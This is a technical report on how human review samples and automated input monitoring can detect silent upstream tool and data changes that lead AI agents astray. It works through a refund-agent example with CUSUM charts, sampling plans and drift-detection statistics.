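# Human review samples and automated monitoring as detectors of silent changes in AI agents' inputs

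## What a silent upstream change is, and two ways to notice one

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that carries out tasks by calling tools. It might look up an order, search a database or edit a file, then act on the results. Other people maintain most of those tools and the data behind them. They rename fields, fix bugs, move servers and let records go out of date, often without knowing which agents rely on those tools and data. Some of these changes visibly stop an agent, but others raise no error, and the agent keeps working with wrong inputs.

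Organisations that run agents often have people check part of the agents' work, and some rely on those people to notice when an input has gone wrong. The main alternative is software that monitors the inputs directly. The choice matters because both draw on the same oversight budget, and because an agent that makes thousands of decisions a day can repeat one upstream mistake many times before anyone investigates.

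### From a tool's answer to a proposal

Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, writes the agent's working cycle as a formula. At each step t an input xₜ reaches the agent, such as a user's message or a value that a tool has returned, and the agent produces an action aₜ:

aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

Here π is the agent's policy, typically a language model with a prompt. R(Mₜ, xₜ) is what the agent retrieves from its stored memory Mₜ given the input xₜ, and gₜ is its current goals. The formula has no term for whether xₜ is true, so if a tool returns a wrong price, the policy still turns it into an action, as it did with yesterday's correct prices.

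The running example is a refund agent at an online shop. When a customer asks for money back, the agent sends the order number to an order-lookup tool. The tool returns a price field, which holds the price paid for the item, and a discount field, which holds the value of any voucher that comes off that price. The agent subtracts the discount from the price and proposes a refund of the difference. A proposal is an action that an agent puts forward and that a person may check before or after it takes effect. The agent makes 2,000 proposals a day.

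Trouble can show up at four points along this path: the inputs the tool returns, the tool calls the agent sends, the proposals, and the outcomes. Software is well suited to checking inputs and tool calls because a tool has a fixed interface. In *SoK*, a survey of agents' reusable skills, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) name the input and output schema as the standard for verifying a tool. A schema check automatically tests whether data or a tool call has the expected fields, types and allowed values. Human reviewers usually check the proposals, since judging a refund can require context. Outcomes are the most reliable evidence, but they arrive last. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) puts the wait for confirmed outcomes at 30 to 180 days in fraud detection and 12 to 36 months in consumer credit. Overpaid refunds are also harder to detect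 from outcomes, because few customers complain that they received too much.

A person who approves every proposal can stop a wrong one before any money moves, but at three minutes each, 2,000 refunds a day would take 100 hours to review. The shop instead has people review a random 2 percent, or 40 proposals, which takes two hours. This review sample cannot stop errors among the other 1,960, but it helps measure how common they are. If reviewers start flagging more of the 40, something has probably changed for the rest as well.

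*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends human checkpoints where intervention can still change the outcome, and audits that do not require people to review every action. It also recommends targeted samples after relevant system changes. This is good advice for announced changes, but nobody knows to take a targeted sample after a change that was not announced.

### Which changes raise an error

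An upstream change is a change in data, a tool or a model that the agent depends on but its operator does not control. It is silent if it raises no error, so the agent keeps working with wrong or altered inputs. Whether a change is silent depends partly on its kind and partly on how strict the tool's developers have been.

Renaming a field usually raises an error. If the lookup tool's developers rename the parameter for the order number, a strict tool rejects the agent's call because it uses the old name. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, injected this fault into multi-step tasks, and agents treated the rejection as a problem in 91.2 percent of trials. They treated the tool's response as a problem in 58.8 percent of trials when it returned a plausible wrong value, and in 26.8 percent when nothing was wrong. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*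 (2026) also found that an automatic validator detected most failures under renamed parameters and similar interface changes, missing only 2 of 22 on one set of tasks and none of 45 on another.

Not every tool is strict, however. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) sent plausible but wrong filter names to 15 public research APIs, the interfaces through which programs query a service. Ten ignored at least one wrong name and returned a success code with the count for the unfiltered query, which was up to 691 times too large. A renamed field in a tool's response can also go unnoticed, because code that looks for the old name finds nothing and the data appears to be missing.

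A validator is much less likely to catch a field that keeps its name but changes its meaning. Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, found a real case in GitHub's server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard through which many agents reach their tools. Versions 1.3.0 and 1.4.0 both accept a request to create a code repository without the "private" field, but 1.3.0 makes the repository public and 1.4.0 makes it private. If an agent omits the field relying on the newer description, and its request reaches an older server after a rollback, it would publish code that it was supposed to keep private. Kim and Kang also found releases of other tools that behaved differently even though their relevant descriptions matched, so comparing descriptions does not reliably catch such changes.

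Data can also go partly missing without an error. When Dip and colleagues asked for more records per page than a service allowed, 6 of the 14 services they could test returned fewer records and reported success. An agent that takes such a page for the whole list will miscount. When a response is completely empty, an agent can make a related mistake and take "no data" to mean "no". In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) re-ran agents with a single tool response altered. Their five agent set-ups passed an average of 4.2 of the ten scenarios with a silently empty result, but all five passed all ten scenarios in which a field did not match its expected form.

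A stale source returns a value that was once right. Mazumder and Lia asked five agents for India's current population but gave them the 2011 census figure, about 1.21 billion, instead of the 2024 figure of about 1.43 billion. Three of the five presented the old number as current, even though the data they received included the year. These were older models, and newer ones may well read dates more carefully. But even newer models often fail when the data contains no clue to the fault. In such tests by Dip and colleagues, three frontier models without extra safeguards gave wrong counts in 70.2 percent of runs with a silent fault.

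The last kind of change is in the model or the software around it. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) traced releases of Qwen Code CLI, a coding agent. One release raised the agent's use of tokens, the units of text that a model processes, by 139 percent and another by 182 percent, and both passed every automated check in a project with more than 300 tests. None of those tests measured how well the agent worked or how much it cost to run. Fixing a tool's version number offers limited protection, because "a pinned version does not pin behavior" (*ProbeID*, 2026). That paper compared 16 MCP servers at two dates and found every recorded version identical, although a reinstall had brought in a different release of an underlying library.

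Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, examined 8,900 servers with more than one published version in the public MCP registry. Between versions, 51.1 percent changed what they advertise, and 40.6 percent did so silently, keeping the same identifiers but rewriting the description or changing the destination. Many of the rewritten descriptions must be harmless. The registry also holds no tool definitions, so changes in what a tool does are not counted. The 40.6 percent is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on harmful changes. Servers also stop working. In *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), the share of remote servers that still worked fell from 72.7 to 52.0 percent in twelve weeks, but a server that has gone away at least tends to produce an error.

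### The refund agent after a change

Suppose the order-lookup tool changes for 5 percent of the orders the refund agent handles. One of those orders is for a $100 coat bought with a $15 voucher, so the correct refund is $85.

In variant A, the discount field comes back empty. The agent treats the blank as zero and proposes $100. In variant B, the discount arrives intact, but the price field switches from the price paid to the list price, which is about 10 percent higher. The agent takes $15 off $110 and proposes $95. Both refunds are too large, and neither lookup raises an error.

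The affected share is the fraction of proposals that a silent change makes wrong. Here it is 5 percent, or 100 refunds a day. In variant A, the 5 percent counts only orders that had a voucher, because a blank discount does no harm on other orders. On average, two of the 100 are among the 40 that people review.

Whether those two lead to anything depends on the catch rate, the probability that a reviewer who checks a wrong proposal flags it. The catch rate depends heavily on what the reviewer sees on the screen. In variant B, a reviewer who checks the $95 refund against the same lookup result finds a price of $110 and a voucher of $15, which give exactly $95. The reviewer would have to open the payment record to see the mistake. Variant A leaves a blank that an alert reviewer might query. Organisations can measure the catch rate with planted errors, which are deliberately wrong proposals placed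 in the review queue.

Reviewers also flag some proposals when nothing upstream has changed, because agents make mistakes of their own and reviewers differ in their judgement. The baseline error rate is the fraction of reviewed proposals they flag under those conditions. If they normally flag two of the 40, the baseline is 5 percent, and a change that adds at most two more flags has to be distinguished from it.

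Detection delay is measured, in days or in proposals, from a change until someone concludes that a change has occurred. Flagging one error does not by itself end the delay. A reviewer may correct the coat refund to $85 on the first afternoon but blame the error on a careless agent, while nearly a hundred other customers a day still receive too much. A false alarm is an alarm raised when no harmful change has occurred, which can happen by chance with a sample of 40.

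### Watching the inputs instead

A drift monitor is software that compares current inputs or outputs with a past reference and raises an alarm when they differ. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 papers, distinguishes data drift, a shift in the distribution of the inputs, from concept drift, a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers. It treats missing values and wrong formats as data quality faults.

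Variant A is such a fault. A schema check that requires a number in the discount field would stop the first affected order, and without that rule a drift monitor could still detect the growing share of blanks. Variant B passes the schema check because the price field holds a valid, believable value. A drift monitor would have to detect a modest rise on one order in twenty. The operator could also regularly send a canary probe, a test order with a known right answer, through the live tool. This would expose variant B at once if the change affects the test order.

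Monitors also have a weakness, because a change in the inputs may do no harm. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) observe in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* that some shifts degrade a model's performance and others do not. In *Expert Monitoring*, Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that predicts which customers will leave a web shop. Its predictions remain sound when the shop's own advertising campaign brings in younger customers, but fail when a competitor's campaign lures young customers away. Both events shift the inputs, so a monitor that uses only the inputs cannot tell them apart. The refund shop's monitor would have the same problem during a holiday sale. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* cites deployed supply-chain models for which every drift test was statistically significant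 but no result mattered to operations.

### The missing comparison

No study published by early December 2026 appears to have tested a human review sample and a drift monitor on the same silent changes and recorded which led to earlier detection, or at what cost, though a few come close.

Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, altered the environments of programs that agents had written, including the meaning of API responses, and compared several automatic detectors on the resulting failures. This design is right for testing automated monitoring, but no human reviewers took part. In *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), human reviewers scored an AI agent's interviews over several months. The share with a deduction for conversation structure fell from 63 to 23 percent, consistent with engineering work in the agent's changelog, so reviewers' scores can reflect a change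 in a system. However, this change was a large, deliberate improvement by the developers, and no drift monitor ran alongside the reviewers for comparison.

The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from medicine. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, used 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital system, taken before and after COVID-19 arrived. A diagnostic classifier's measured accuracy stayed roughly flat through the first wave, while a drift detector that monitored the images and the classifier's outputs raised an alarm, with some delay. The detector caught a change that the accuracy measure did not show, but the flat accuracy also suggests that the drift did the classifier little harm overall, so the alarm may have been false in the sense above. Kore and colleagues would still value it as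 a prompt to re-test the model. The study is only a partial comparison because it tracked a classifier's accuracy rather than having people review an agent's proposals.

The answer therefore has to come from indirect evidence: calculations of how soon a sample of a given size would show a change, separate experiments on reviewers and detectors, incident records, individual cases, and tests in which organisations deliberately plant faults. These results must be combined carefully, because a catch rate from one experiment and a detector's miss rate from another seldom concern the same change.

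## How many reviews it takes to detect a change

A random review sample can reveal a silent change in two ways. A reviewer may find a wrong refund and trace it to its source, which can happen within days. Or the share of flagged refunds may rise until someone asks why, which usually takes much longer and can take years if the change is small.

### The chance of at least one catch

Let f be the affected share and s the catch rate. A randomly chosen review catches an affected proposal with probability f × s, because the proposal has to be affected and the reviewer has to flag it. If reviews are independent, the chance that n of them all fail is (1 − fs)ⁿ, so

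P(at least one catch) = 1 − (1 − fs)ⁿ

For the refund agent, f is 5 percent. Suppose s is 40 percent, which is an assumed rate, not a measured one. Each review then has a 2 percent chance of catching a wrong refund, and one day's 40 reviews have a 1 − 0.98⁴⁰ = 55 percent chance of catching at least one. A 95 percent chance takes 149 reviews, or 3.7 days. Reviewers who never missed a wrong refund would need only 59. The number of reviews needed for a 95 percent chance is approximately 3 divided by fs.

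Epidemiologists use the same formula to plan surveys for rare infections. *Baseline molecular surveillance of monkeypox virus in wildlife and exotic animals* applied it to 1,248 archived animal samples from Thailand. If 0.5 percent of the animals had carried the virus, there would have been a 99.8 percent chance that at least one sample tested positive. That calculation assumes a perfect test. If the test found only 40 percent of infections, the chance would fall to 92 percent.

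If the tool change affects only 0.5 percent of refunds, the shop needs about 1,500 reviews, which take 37 days, for a 95 percent chance of catching a wrong refund. The number of wrong refunds paid by then is about the same as when the change affects more refunds. Each wrong refund has a 2 percent chance of being sampled and a 40 percent chance of being flagged if sampled, so its chance of being caught is 0.8 percent. On average, the agent makes 125 wrong refunds before the first catch, whether it makes 100 a day or 10. Only a larger sample or a better catch rate lowers that number.

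The number of reviews needed also depends on how reviewers pick their 40. If they take 40 refunds in a row from the same hour, and the fault comes and goes because only one of several servers has it, the reviews largely repeat each other. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* gives the standard correction for animals sampled in herds, which is to multiply the sample size by 1 + (b − 1)ρ, where b is the number sampled from each group and ρ is the correlation within a group. With 40 refunds from one hour and a modest correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 2.95, and 149 reviews become about 440. Spreading the 40 over the whole day avoids most of this increase without adding reviews.

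### Why one catch is not yet detection

The calculation so far assumes that one caught error is enough to reveal the change, but a reviewer may take it for one of the agent's ordinary mistakes. If the baseline error rate is 3 percent, reviewers flag at least one refund on 70 percent of days when nothing has changed. The 3.7 days are therefore only the time to a first clue.

If nobody investigates single flags, the shop has to notice that the flag rate has risen. The change adds fs, or 2 percentage points, and takes the rate from 3 to about 5 percent. The usual formula for the number of reviews needed to tell a rate p₁ from a baseline p₀ is

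n = [z₁√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

Setting z₁ to 1.645 means that an unchanged agent triggers a false alarm in 5 percent of tests, and setting z₂ to 0.84 gives the test an 80 percent chance of detecting a real rise to p₁. The shop then needs about 540 reviews, which take 13 to 14 days, and the agent makes about 1,350 wrong refunds in that time. In a sample of that size, reviewers would flag about 16 refunds before the change and about 27 after it, so the shop would raise the alarm at roughly 23.

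Small changes take far more reviews to detect, because the required number grows with the inverse square of the rise. The table assumes a 40 percent catch rate, a 3 percent baseline and 40 reviews a day.

| Affected share | Reviews for a 95% chance of one catch | Reviews to notice the higher flag rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 36 (1 day) | about 50 (1 to 2 days) |
| 5% | 149 (3.7 days) | about 540 (13 to 14 days) |
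| 1% | 748 (19 days) | about 11,700 (10 months) |
| 0.5% | about 1,500 (37 days) | about 46,000 (over 3 years) |

At this sample size, the flag rate is useless for detecting a change that affects one refund in 200. Detection also takes more reviews when the baseline flag rate is higher. If reviewers normally flagged 5 percent, detecting the same 2-point rise would take about 820 reviews instead of 540.

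The easiest improvement is to have reviewers record why they flagged each refund. Suppose they normally tag one review in 1,000 as "voucher not deducted". In variant A, where the discount field comes back blank, the change raises that to 21 in 1,000. Two or more such tags within 142 reviews would be a good reason to investigate, because the chance of seeing them is 80 percent after the change and less than 1 percent without it. The shop therefore has an 80 percent chance of detecting the change within 3.6 days instead of two weeks, with fewer false alarms per test. Reviewers don't have to know that the tool is at fault, but they do have to describe the same symptom in the same way, which is easier with a short list of reasons than with free text.

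Tags help much less with variant B's list-price error, which reviewers rarely flag because they can't see it in the lookup result.

### Charts that accumulate evidence

The 540-review test requires someone to decide when to start counting. If the shop tests in consecutive blocks of 540, the change will usually begin partway through a block, and reviews from before the change will dilute the evidence. If the shop instead checks the running count against the same limit every day, each extra check adds another chance of a false alarm.

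Control charts deal with this problem. The statistician E. S. Page introduced the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, in 1954. Saccucci, Lucas and colleagues, in *A Closer Look at the Equivalence of Bernoulli and Geometric CUSUM Control*, give the version for results that are either pass or fail:

Bᵢ = max(0, Bᵢ₋₁ + Xᵢ − k)

Xᵢ is 1 if reviewers flag proposal i and 0 if they don't. The constant k lies between the baseline rate and the rate the shop wants to detect. For rates of 3 and 5 percent, k is 0.039. Each flag raises the total by 0.961 and each clean review lowers it by 0.039, so about 25 clean reviews cancel one flag. The total never drops below zero, so a long stretch with few flags before the change can't offset the flags that come after it. The chart raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold h.

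Reynolds and Stoumbos, who proposed this version in 1999, also worked out an approximation for choosing h. For the refund agent, a threshold of about 7.3 gives one false alarm per 10,800 reviews, or roughly every nine months, which matches the block test's rate. The chart then takes about 530 reviews on average to detect the rise to 5 percent. This is only slightly fewer than 540, as expected, since the chart can use only the evidence in the reviews. But with the chart, nobody at the shop has to guess when the change began.

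The method becomes much faster when combined with tags. Saccucci and colleagues explain that a rule that raises an alarm after two flags within m reviews is a simple CUSUM. If the shop runs the voucher rule continuously with m = 142, the average delay is about 98 reviews, or two and a half days, and false alarms come about every seven months. But a shop that watched ten causes with the same baseline would get a false alarm about every three weeks. That still seems acceptable if checking an alarm means looking at a few lookup results.

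George Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM is optimal for detecting a one-sided change, and Saccucci and colleagues know of no procedure shown to beat a well-designed CUSUM. They also report that the chemical company DuPont ran more than 100,000 CUSUM charts daily, so the method is practical at scale. DuPont usually started the charts at half the threshold instead of zero. This "headstart" is useful after a repair because the chart reaches its threshold sooner if the repair didn't work.

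The optimality result assumes that the baseline is known, and for AI agents it often isn't. After a month of reviews, the shop would know its 3 percent baseline only to within about one percentage point, which is half the rise it hopes to detect. Each new version of the agent may also have a different baseline. Published design tables, such as those in *Choosing parameter values for a geometric CUSUM chart* for baselines from 0.1 to 4 percent, help with choosing k and h, but the shop still has to estimate the baseline.

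Errors that come in runs also make false alarms more frequent. In *Monitoring Markov Dependent Observations with a Log-Likelihood Based CUSUM*, Mousavi and Reynolds took a chart with a baseline error rate of 1 percent that gives a false alarm every 29,249 observations if errors are independent. With a correlation of 0.05 between successive results, false alarms came every 18,465 observations, and with a correlation of 0.20, every 6,988. Reviews of a refund agent could easily contain such runs, for instance when one confusing promotion leads to many similar orders or when a strict reviewer takes over the afternoon shift.

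### Daily reviews or a weekly batch

The shop could also do its 280 weekly reviews in one batch. This takes the same work and may be easier to schedule, but a change that begins just after one batch goes unseen until the next. If reviewers draw the 280 from the whole preceding week, the average time to a first catch in the 5 percent example is about 4.7 days, compared with 1.25 days when reviews are spread over every day. At 100 wrong refunds a day, the shop would issue about 350 more of them before the first catch.

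Mousavi and Reynolds compared the two approaches for detecting a rise in the defect rate. Their batch chart counted defects in each group of 100 observations and raised an alarm at five or more. Their CUSUM chart updated after every observation. They set both charts to give a false alarm about once every 17,000 observations, with a baseline defect rate of 1 percent and a correlation of 0.05 between successive results. When the defect rate doubled to 2 percent, the batch chart took 1,678 observations on average to detect the change, and the CUSUM took 848. When the rate jumped to 50 percent, the batch chart took 57 on average and the CUSUM took 10.

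The batch chart is slower for a different reason in each case. After a large jump, five defects turn up almost at once, but nobody acts until the batch is complete. Mousavi and Reynolds also tried a batch chart that stops at the fifth defect. That cut the delay for the 50 percent jump from 57 observations to under 10, but for the doubling to 2 percent it only cut the delay from 1,678 to 1,658. Each new batch starts from zero, so three or four defects in one batch don't count toward the five needed in the next. A shop that has to work in weekly batches can fix this by carrying a CUSUM over from week to week, but it still has to wait for the next batch. Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, proved more generally that if past review results alone determine when to review, the worst-case delay includes the wait for the next review on top of the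 time needed to gather evidence.

### Returning to full review after an error

A fixed sample stays the same size no matter how many defects inspectors find. In 1943, Harold Dodge, a pioneer of statistical quality control, proposed a plan that adjusts the amount of inspection to the results. As Hryniewicz (2011) describes it in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, inspectors first check every item until i items in a row have passed. They then check only a fraction r of the items until they find a defect, at which point they go back to checking every item.

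This is attractive for agents, because full review before payment both limits the damage and gathers evidence quickly. The difficulty is the baseline. In the long run, the share of items that inspectors check is

F = r / (r + (1 − r)(1 − p)ⁱ)

where p is the share of checked items that they reject. Take r = 2 percent, i = 50 and the refund agent's usual 3 percent flag rate. The shop would return to full review about once a day with nothing wrong upstream, and each time reviewers would check about 120 refunds before they could stop. They would check 8.6 percent of all refunds overall, which takes more than eight hours a day instead of two. After the change, this would rise to 21 percent, or 21 hours a day.

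Dodge designed the plan for factories where defects are much rarer. At a defect rate of 0.1 percent, the same sampling would run for 50,000 items on average before finding a defect. Even so, Hryniewicz calls the immediate return to full inspection the plan's weakest point. In 1951 Dodge and Mary Torrey published a version that returns to full inspection only if a second defect is found within the next k items. With k = 50 this would do little for the refund agent, because reviewers who flag 3 percent of refunds have a 78 percent chance of flagging another within 50 reviews. But if reviewers tag each flag with its cause, and the second flag must have the same rare tag as the first, the chance is only about 5 percent, which makes Dodge's plan workable for agents.

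Waiting for a second defect also delays the response to a sudden deterioration. Dodge and Torrey's remedy was to check the next four items after any defect. A shop could improve on this by checking four refunds that resemble the flagged one. If a refund failed to account for a voucher, checking refunds on four other recent voucher orders would be more informative than checking the next four refunds.

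The plan's guarantee also assumes a steady defect rate, which silent changes violate. Dodge showed that, under this assumption, the plan keeps the average share of defects that get through below a fixed limit. *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan* (Lieberman, 1953) proved that a different limit holds without it. For r = 2 percent and i = 50, and with inspectors who miss nothing, the limit rises from about 4 percent to 49 percent. The higher figure is very pessimistic, since it describes a process that works well during full inspection and fails as soon as sampling begins. Hryniewicz cites the objection that only an all-knowing "evil demon" could arrange this. An upstream change isn't timed to evade inspection, but it does make the defect rate unsteady, so the 4 percent limit doesn't apply.

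The US military standard *MIL-STD-1916* requires full inspection whenever production conditions stop being stable, which is a sensible way to handle known changes. An agent's operator could adopt the same rule for announced tool updates, but would still depend on the first flag to learn of a silent change.

### Aiming reviews at likely errors

All of this assumes that reviewers choose proposals at random. If some proposals are more likely to be wrong than others, it seems wasteful to check them all equally often. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, studied a way to favour likely errors without distorting the estimated error rate. It has three steps:

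1. Divide the items into groups, called strata, and give each group a share of the reviews that matches its size.
2. Within each group, choose items with a probability that rises with a score for how likely they are to be wrong, such as the model's own uncertainty.
3. Weight each result to undo the favouritism. If an item was five times as likely to be chosen as under random sampling, an error in it counts for a fifth.

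Tests on six datasets compared this method's mean squared error with that of random sampling. On 342,035 items from a private source, of which the model got 0.44 percent wrong, 500 targeted reviews were about 6.3 times as efficient, so random sampling would have needed roughly 3,000 reviews for an equally precise estimate. The gain was about ninefold on handwritten digits but only 1.4-fold on credit defaults, where the model was wrong 19 percent of the time. The method works best when errors are rare and the scores are good at finding them. When the scores are poor, sampling by score alone can do worse than random sampling. It did slightly worse on a small breast cancer dataset, where adding the strata produced a 1.65-fold gain.

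These are impressive gains for measuring a known kind of error. But the scores reflect which proposals tended to be wrong in the past, and a silent change may create errors in proposals that score as low-risk. A refund based on a wrong but believable price, for example, can look like a very easy case. Suppose the shop regards simple, single-item orders as safe and reviews them at a tenth of the average rate, and the tool change affects only those orders. Affected refunds then make up 0.5 percent of the review sample instead of 5 percent. The chance of catching one on a given day drops from 55 to 8 percent, and reaching a 95 percent chance takes 37 days instead of 3.7.

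The weights don't solve this. They make the estimate correct on average over many samples, but most of those samples contain no affected refund, and a few contain one that counts as ten. On most days, the shop would therefore see a reassuringly low error rate. If the score gives some refunds no chance of selection, the estimate is wrong even on average.

Veterinary surveys that concentrate on high-risk animals have the same weakness. Their sample size formulas, listed in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, require an estimate of the relative risk in each group, which nobody has for a fault that hasn't happened yet. Koebler, Decker and colleagues (2025), in *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention*, request labels only when an automatic estimate of the model's accuracy becomes too uncertain. But they built their method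 for gradual shifts, not for sudden ones such as a price field changing its meaning overnight.

The strata offer better protection, because each stratum keeps its share of reviews whatever the scores are. This works if the strata follow the agent's dependencies, with separate strata for orders that go through different tools, data sources or software versions. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro used the model version as one of the criteria for stratifying their private dataset. A shop can also choose part of its sample at random. Suppose it chooses 20 of its 40 daily reviews that way, a change affects 5 percent of refunds, and reviewers catch 40 percent of the wrong ones they see. The random half alone then has a 95 percent chance of catching a wrong refund within seven and a half days, whichever refunds the change affects.

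## What watching the inputs adds to review

The shop's reviewers check 40 refunds a day, while software can read all 2,000 order lookups at almost no extra cost. A drift monitor therefore has fifty times as much data, but those data are inputs and don't include a judgment of whether each refund was right. The monitor may find a change within hours or, in practice, never, depending on how strongly the change affects the quantity it tracks.

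### The refund example from the monitor's side

In variant A, the discount field comes back blank. Suppose this normally happens on 1 percent of orders because of small, long-standing faults, and that orders without a voucher carry a zero. The monitor counts about 20 blanks on a normal day, with a standard deviation of √(2,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 4.4. After the change, 6 percent of the fields are blank, or 120 a day, which is more than 22 standard deviations above normal.

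The alarm can go off before the end of the day. If the shop sets the limit at 34 blanks a day, chance alone produces an alarm about once a year. After the change, the count reaches 34 within about 570 orders, by which time the agent has made about 28 wrong refunds. The review sample reveals the change through the flag rate only after about 1,350 wrong refunds, or about 360 if reviewers tag their flags. Real counts vary more than this calculation assumes because blanks tend to come in clusters, but the rise would be hard to miss even if the standard deviation were five times as large.

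Variant B is much harder for the monitor. The price field now shows the list price on 5 percent of orders, and the list price is about 10 percent higher, so the mean price rises by only 0.5 percent. Prices in a shop that sells both socks and coats vary enormously. If their standard deviation equals their mean, the average of N orders has a standard error of 1/√N of the mean. A rise of three standard errors then requires

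0.005 = 3/√N, so N = 600² = 360,000

That is 180 days of orders and 18,000 overpaid refunds. The calculation also assumes that the shop knows its normal mean exactly and that nothing else moves it. Over half a year, new stock and ordinary price rises would move the mean by more than 0.5 percent, so in practice this monitor wouldn't detect variant B.

A reviewer who opens the payment record does much better. If that reviewer catches 90 percent of the affected refunds, again an assumed rate, the shop has a 95 percent chance of at least one catch within 66 reviews, or 1.6 days. A price that differs from the payment record should be rare in normal times, so one or two such flags would be enough to make someone look at the tool. But if opening the record lengthens each review from three minutes to five and the shop keeps to two hours of review a day, reviewers check 24 refunds a day instead of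 40 and need 2.75 days for the same 66 reviews.

The monitor does badly here because it tracks the mean price, and software could track something better. It could divide each price by the catalogue's list price, which removes the price difference between products such as socks and coats. If this ratio normally averages 0.91 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the change raises the average by about 0.0045, which equals three standard errors after about 4,400 orders, or just over two days. Software that compared every price with the payment record would find the first affected order. But someone has to think of these checks beforehand, while a reviewer with the payment record open can notice a discrepancy that nobody wrote a rule for.

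A shop that can't predict which field will change may monitor all of them. If it tests 100 fields every day, each with a 1 percent chance of a false alarm, it will get about one false alarm a day, enough that staff would probably stop looking into them. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025), a position paper on clinical AI, recommends statistical corrections for running many monitors at once.

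The simplest correction is a stricter limit for each field. Suppose the shop wants one false alarm in nine months across all 100 fields, as with its review chart. Each test can then raise a false alarm only once in 27,000 days, which requires a limit of about four standard errors instead of three. In variant A, the limit rises from 34 blanks to 41, and the count reaches it after about 680 orders instead of 570. In variant B, the wait grows from 180 days to 320. Stricter limits therefore add little delay for large shifts but a lot for small ones.

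### Letting the inputs decide when to review

No correction of this kind helps with shifts that are real but harmless, such as a holiday sale. The shop can still make use of an input alarm, though, by treating it as a reason to review more refunds rather than as proof that refunds are wrong. Cao's theorem, from November 2026, puts a value on doing so. It uses five quantities:

- τ is the highest error rate the shop accepts. An input shift that keeps errors at or below τ counts as harmless.
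- r is the error rate after the change, which is above τ.
- b is the fraction of proposals that people review, on average, while nothing is wrong.
- A sets the false-alarm limit. As long as the error rate stays at or below τ, the chance of an alarm within the first m proposals must be at most m/A, for every m.
- h(r) is the average evidence that one review provides after the change, h(r) = r log(r/τ) + (1 − r) log((1 − r)/(1 − τ)), with natural logarithms. It is zero if r equals τ and grows as r moves away from it.

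The theorem concerns rules that use only past reviews to decide what to review next. It states that their worst-case delay, measured in proposals, is to first order at least

(log A)/h(r) + 1/b

"Worst-case" means the average delay when the change comes at the least favourable moment, after the least favourable history.

The second term is the wait until someone reviews a proposal made after the change. Until then, past reviews contain no trace of the change, so the review schedule doesn't adjust to it. The budget leaves gaps between reviews that average about 1/b proposals. Scheduling can't shorten them all, because bunching reviews together leaves longer gaps elsewhere. In the worst case, the change comes just after a review and the shop waits the whole gap.

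Evidence begins to accumulate only then, and this is the first term. Even if people reviewed every proposal from then on, they would gain h(r) of evidence per proposal on average, and they need about log A in total to raise an alarm without breaking the false-alarm limit.

Input monitoring can remove the wait. In Cao's version, software divides the proposals into blocks and compares each block's average inputs with a reference. If the difference exceeds a set amount, people review every proposal in the next block. The alarm still depends only on what the reviewers find, so an input shift alone can't set it off. If the harmful change also shifts the inputs, the delay is (log A)/h(r) to first order, without the 1/b. If the inputs don't shift, the wait remains under every rule, including rules that use the inputs.

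For the refund agent, τ is the usual 3 percent flag rate, r is the 5 percent rate after the change, and A is 1,000. Then h(r) is 0.00575 and log A is 6.9, so the shop needs about 1,200 reviews. If it reviews a fixed 2 percent of proposals, this takes 30 days, and the agent makes 3,000 wrong refunds in that time. If an input alarm leads the shop to review every proposal, it reaches 1,200 reviews in about 14 hours, and only 60 of those proposals are wrong because of the change. Both cases take 60 hours of work at three minutes per review, but after an alarm the shop has to fit those hours into a day instead of spreading them over a month.

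Nearly all of this gain comes from no longer holding the review rate at 2 percent. The theorem's 1/b contributes very little, since at that rate it is only 50 proposals, or a little over half an hour. The shop could also review more proposals after a suspicious run of flags, as in Dodge's plan, without monitoring the inputs. The lower bound for such a rule is about 1,250 proposals, but whether any rule achieves it is an open question. In Cao's simulations, the fastest of 12 rules based on past reviews exceeded the delay of full review by 33 to 39 times 1/b. If the same multiple applied to the shop, the extra delay would be 1,650 to 1,950 proposals, or most of a day.

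The theorem is also asymptotic, so it becomes accurate only as A grows very large and b shrinks accordingly. A more exact version subtracts 3 log(log A)/h(r), about 1,000 proposals with the shop's numbers, and then a further constant, which leaves almost no guarantee. The 1,200 is therefore best read as a guide to the scale of the problem.

Cao's false-alarm standard is stricter than that of the 540-review test, which allowed a 5 percent chance of a false alarm at one planned moment. Cao's limit has to hold however often the shop checks, and under every harmless input shift. Requiring a long average time between false alarms isn't enough, as Cao shows with a rule that chooses at random at the start. With 98 percent probability it raises an alarm immediately, and otherwise people review everything. Its average review rate is 2 percent and its average time to a false alarm can be very long,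 but nobody would want to use it.

Even so, A = 1,000 is a lenient setting, because m/A reaches 1 after 1,000 proposals, or half a day. To keep the chance of a false alarm in a month below 5 percent, the shop would need an A of 1.2 million. That doubles the number of reviews to about 2,400, which takes 61 days at a fixed 2 percent or 29 hours with full review.

### The input trigger on census data

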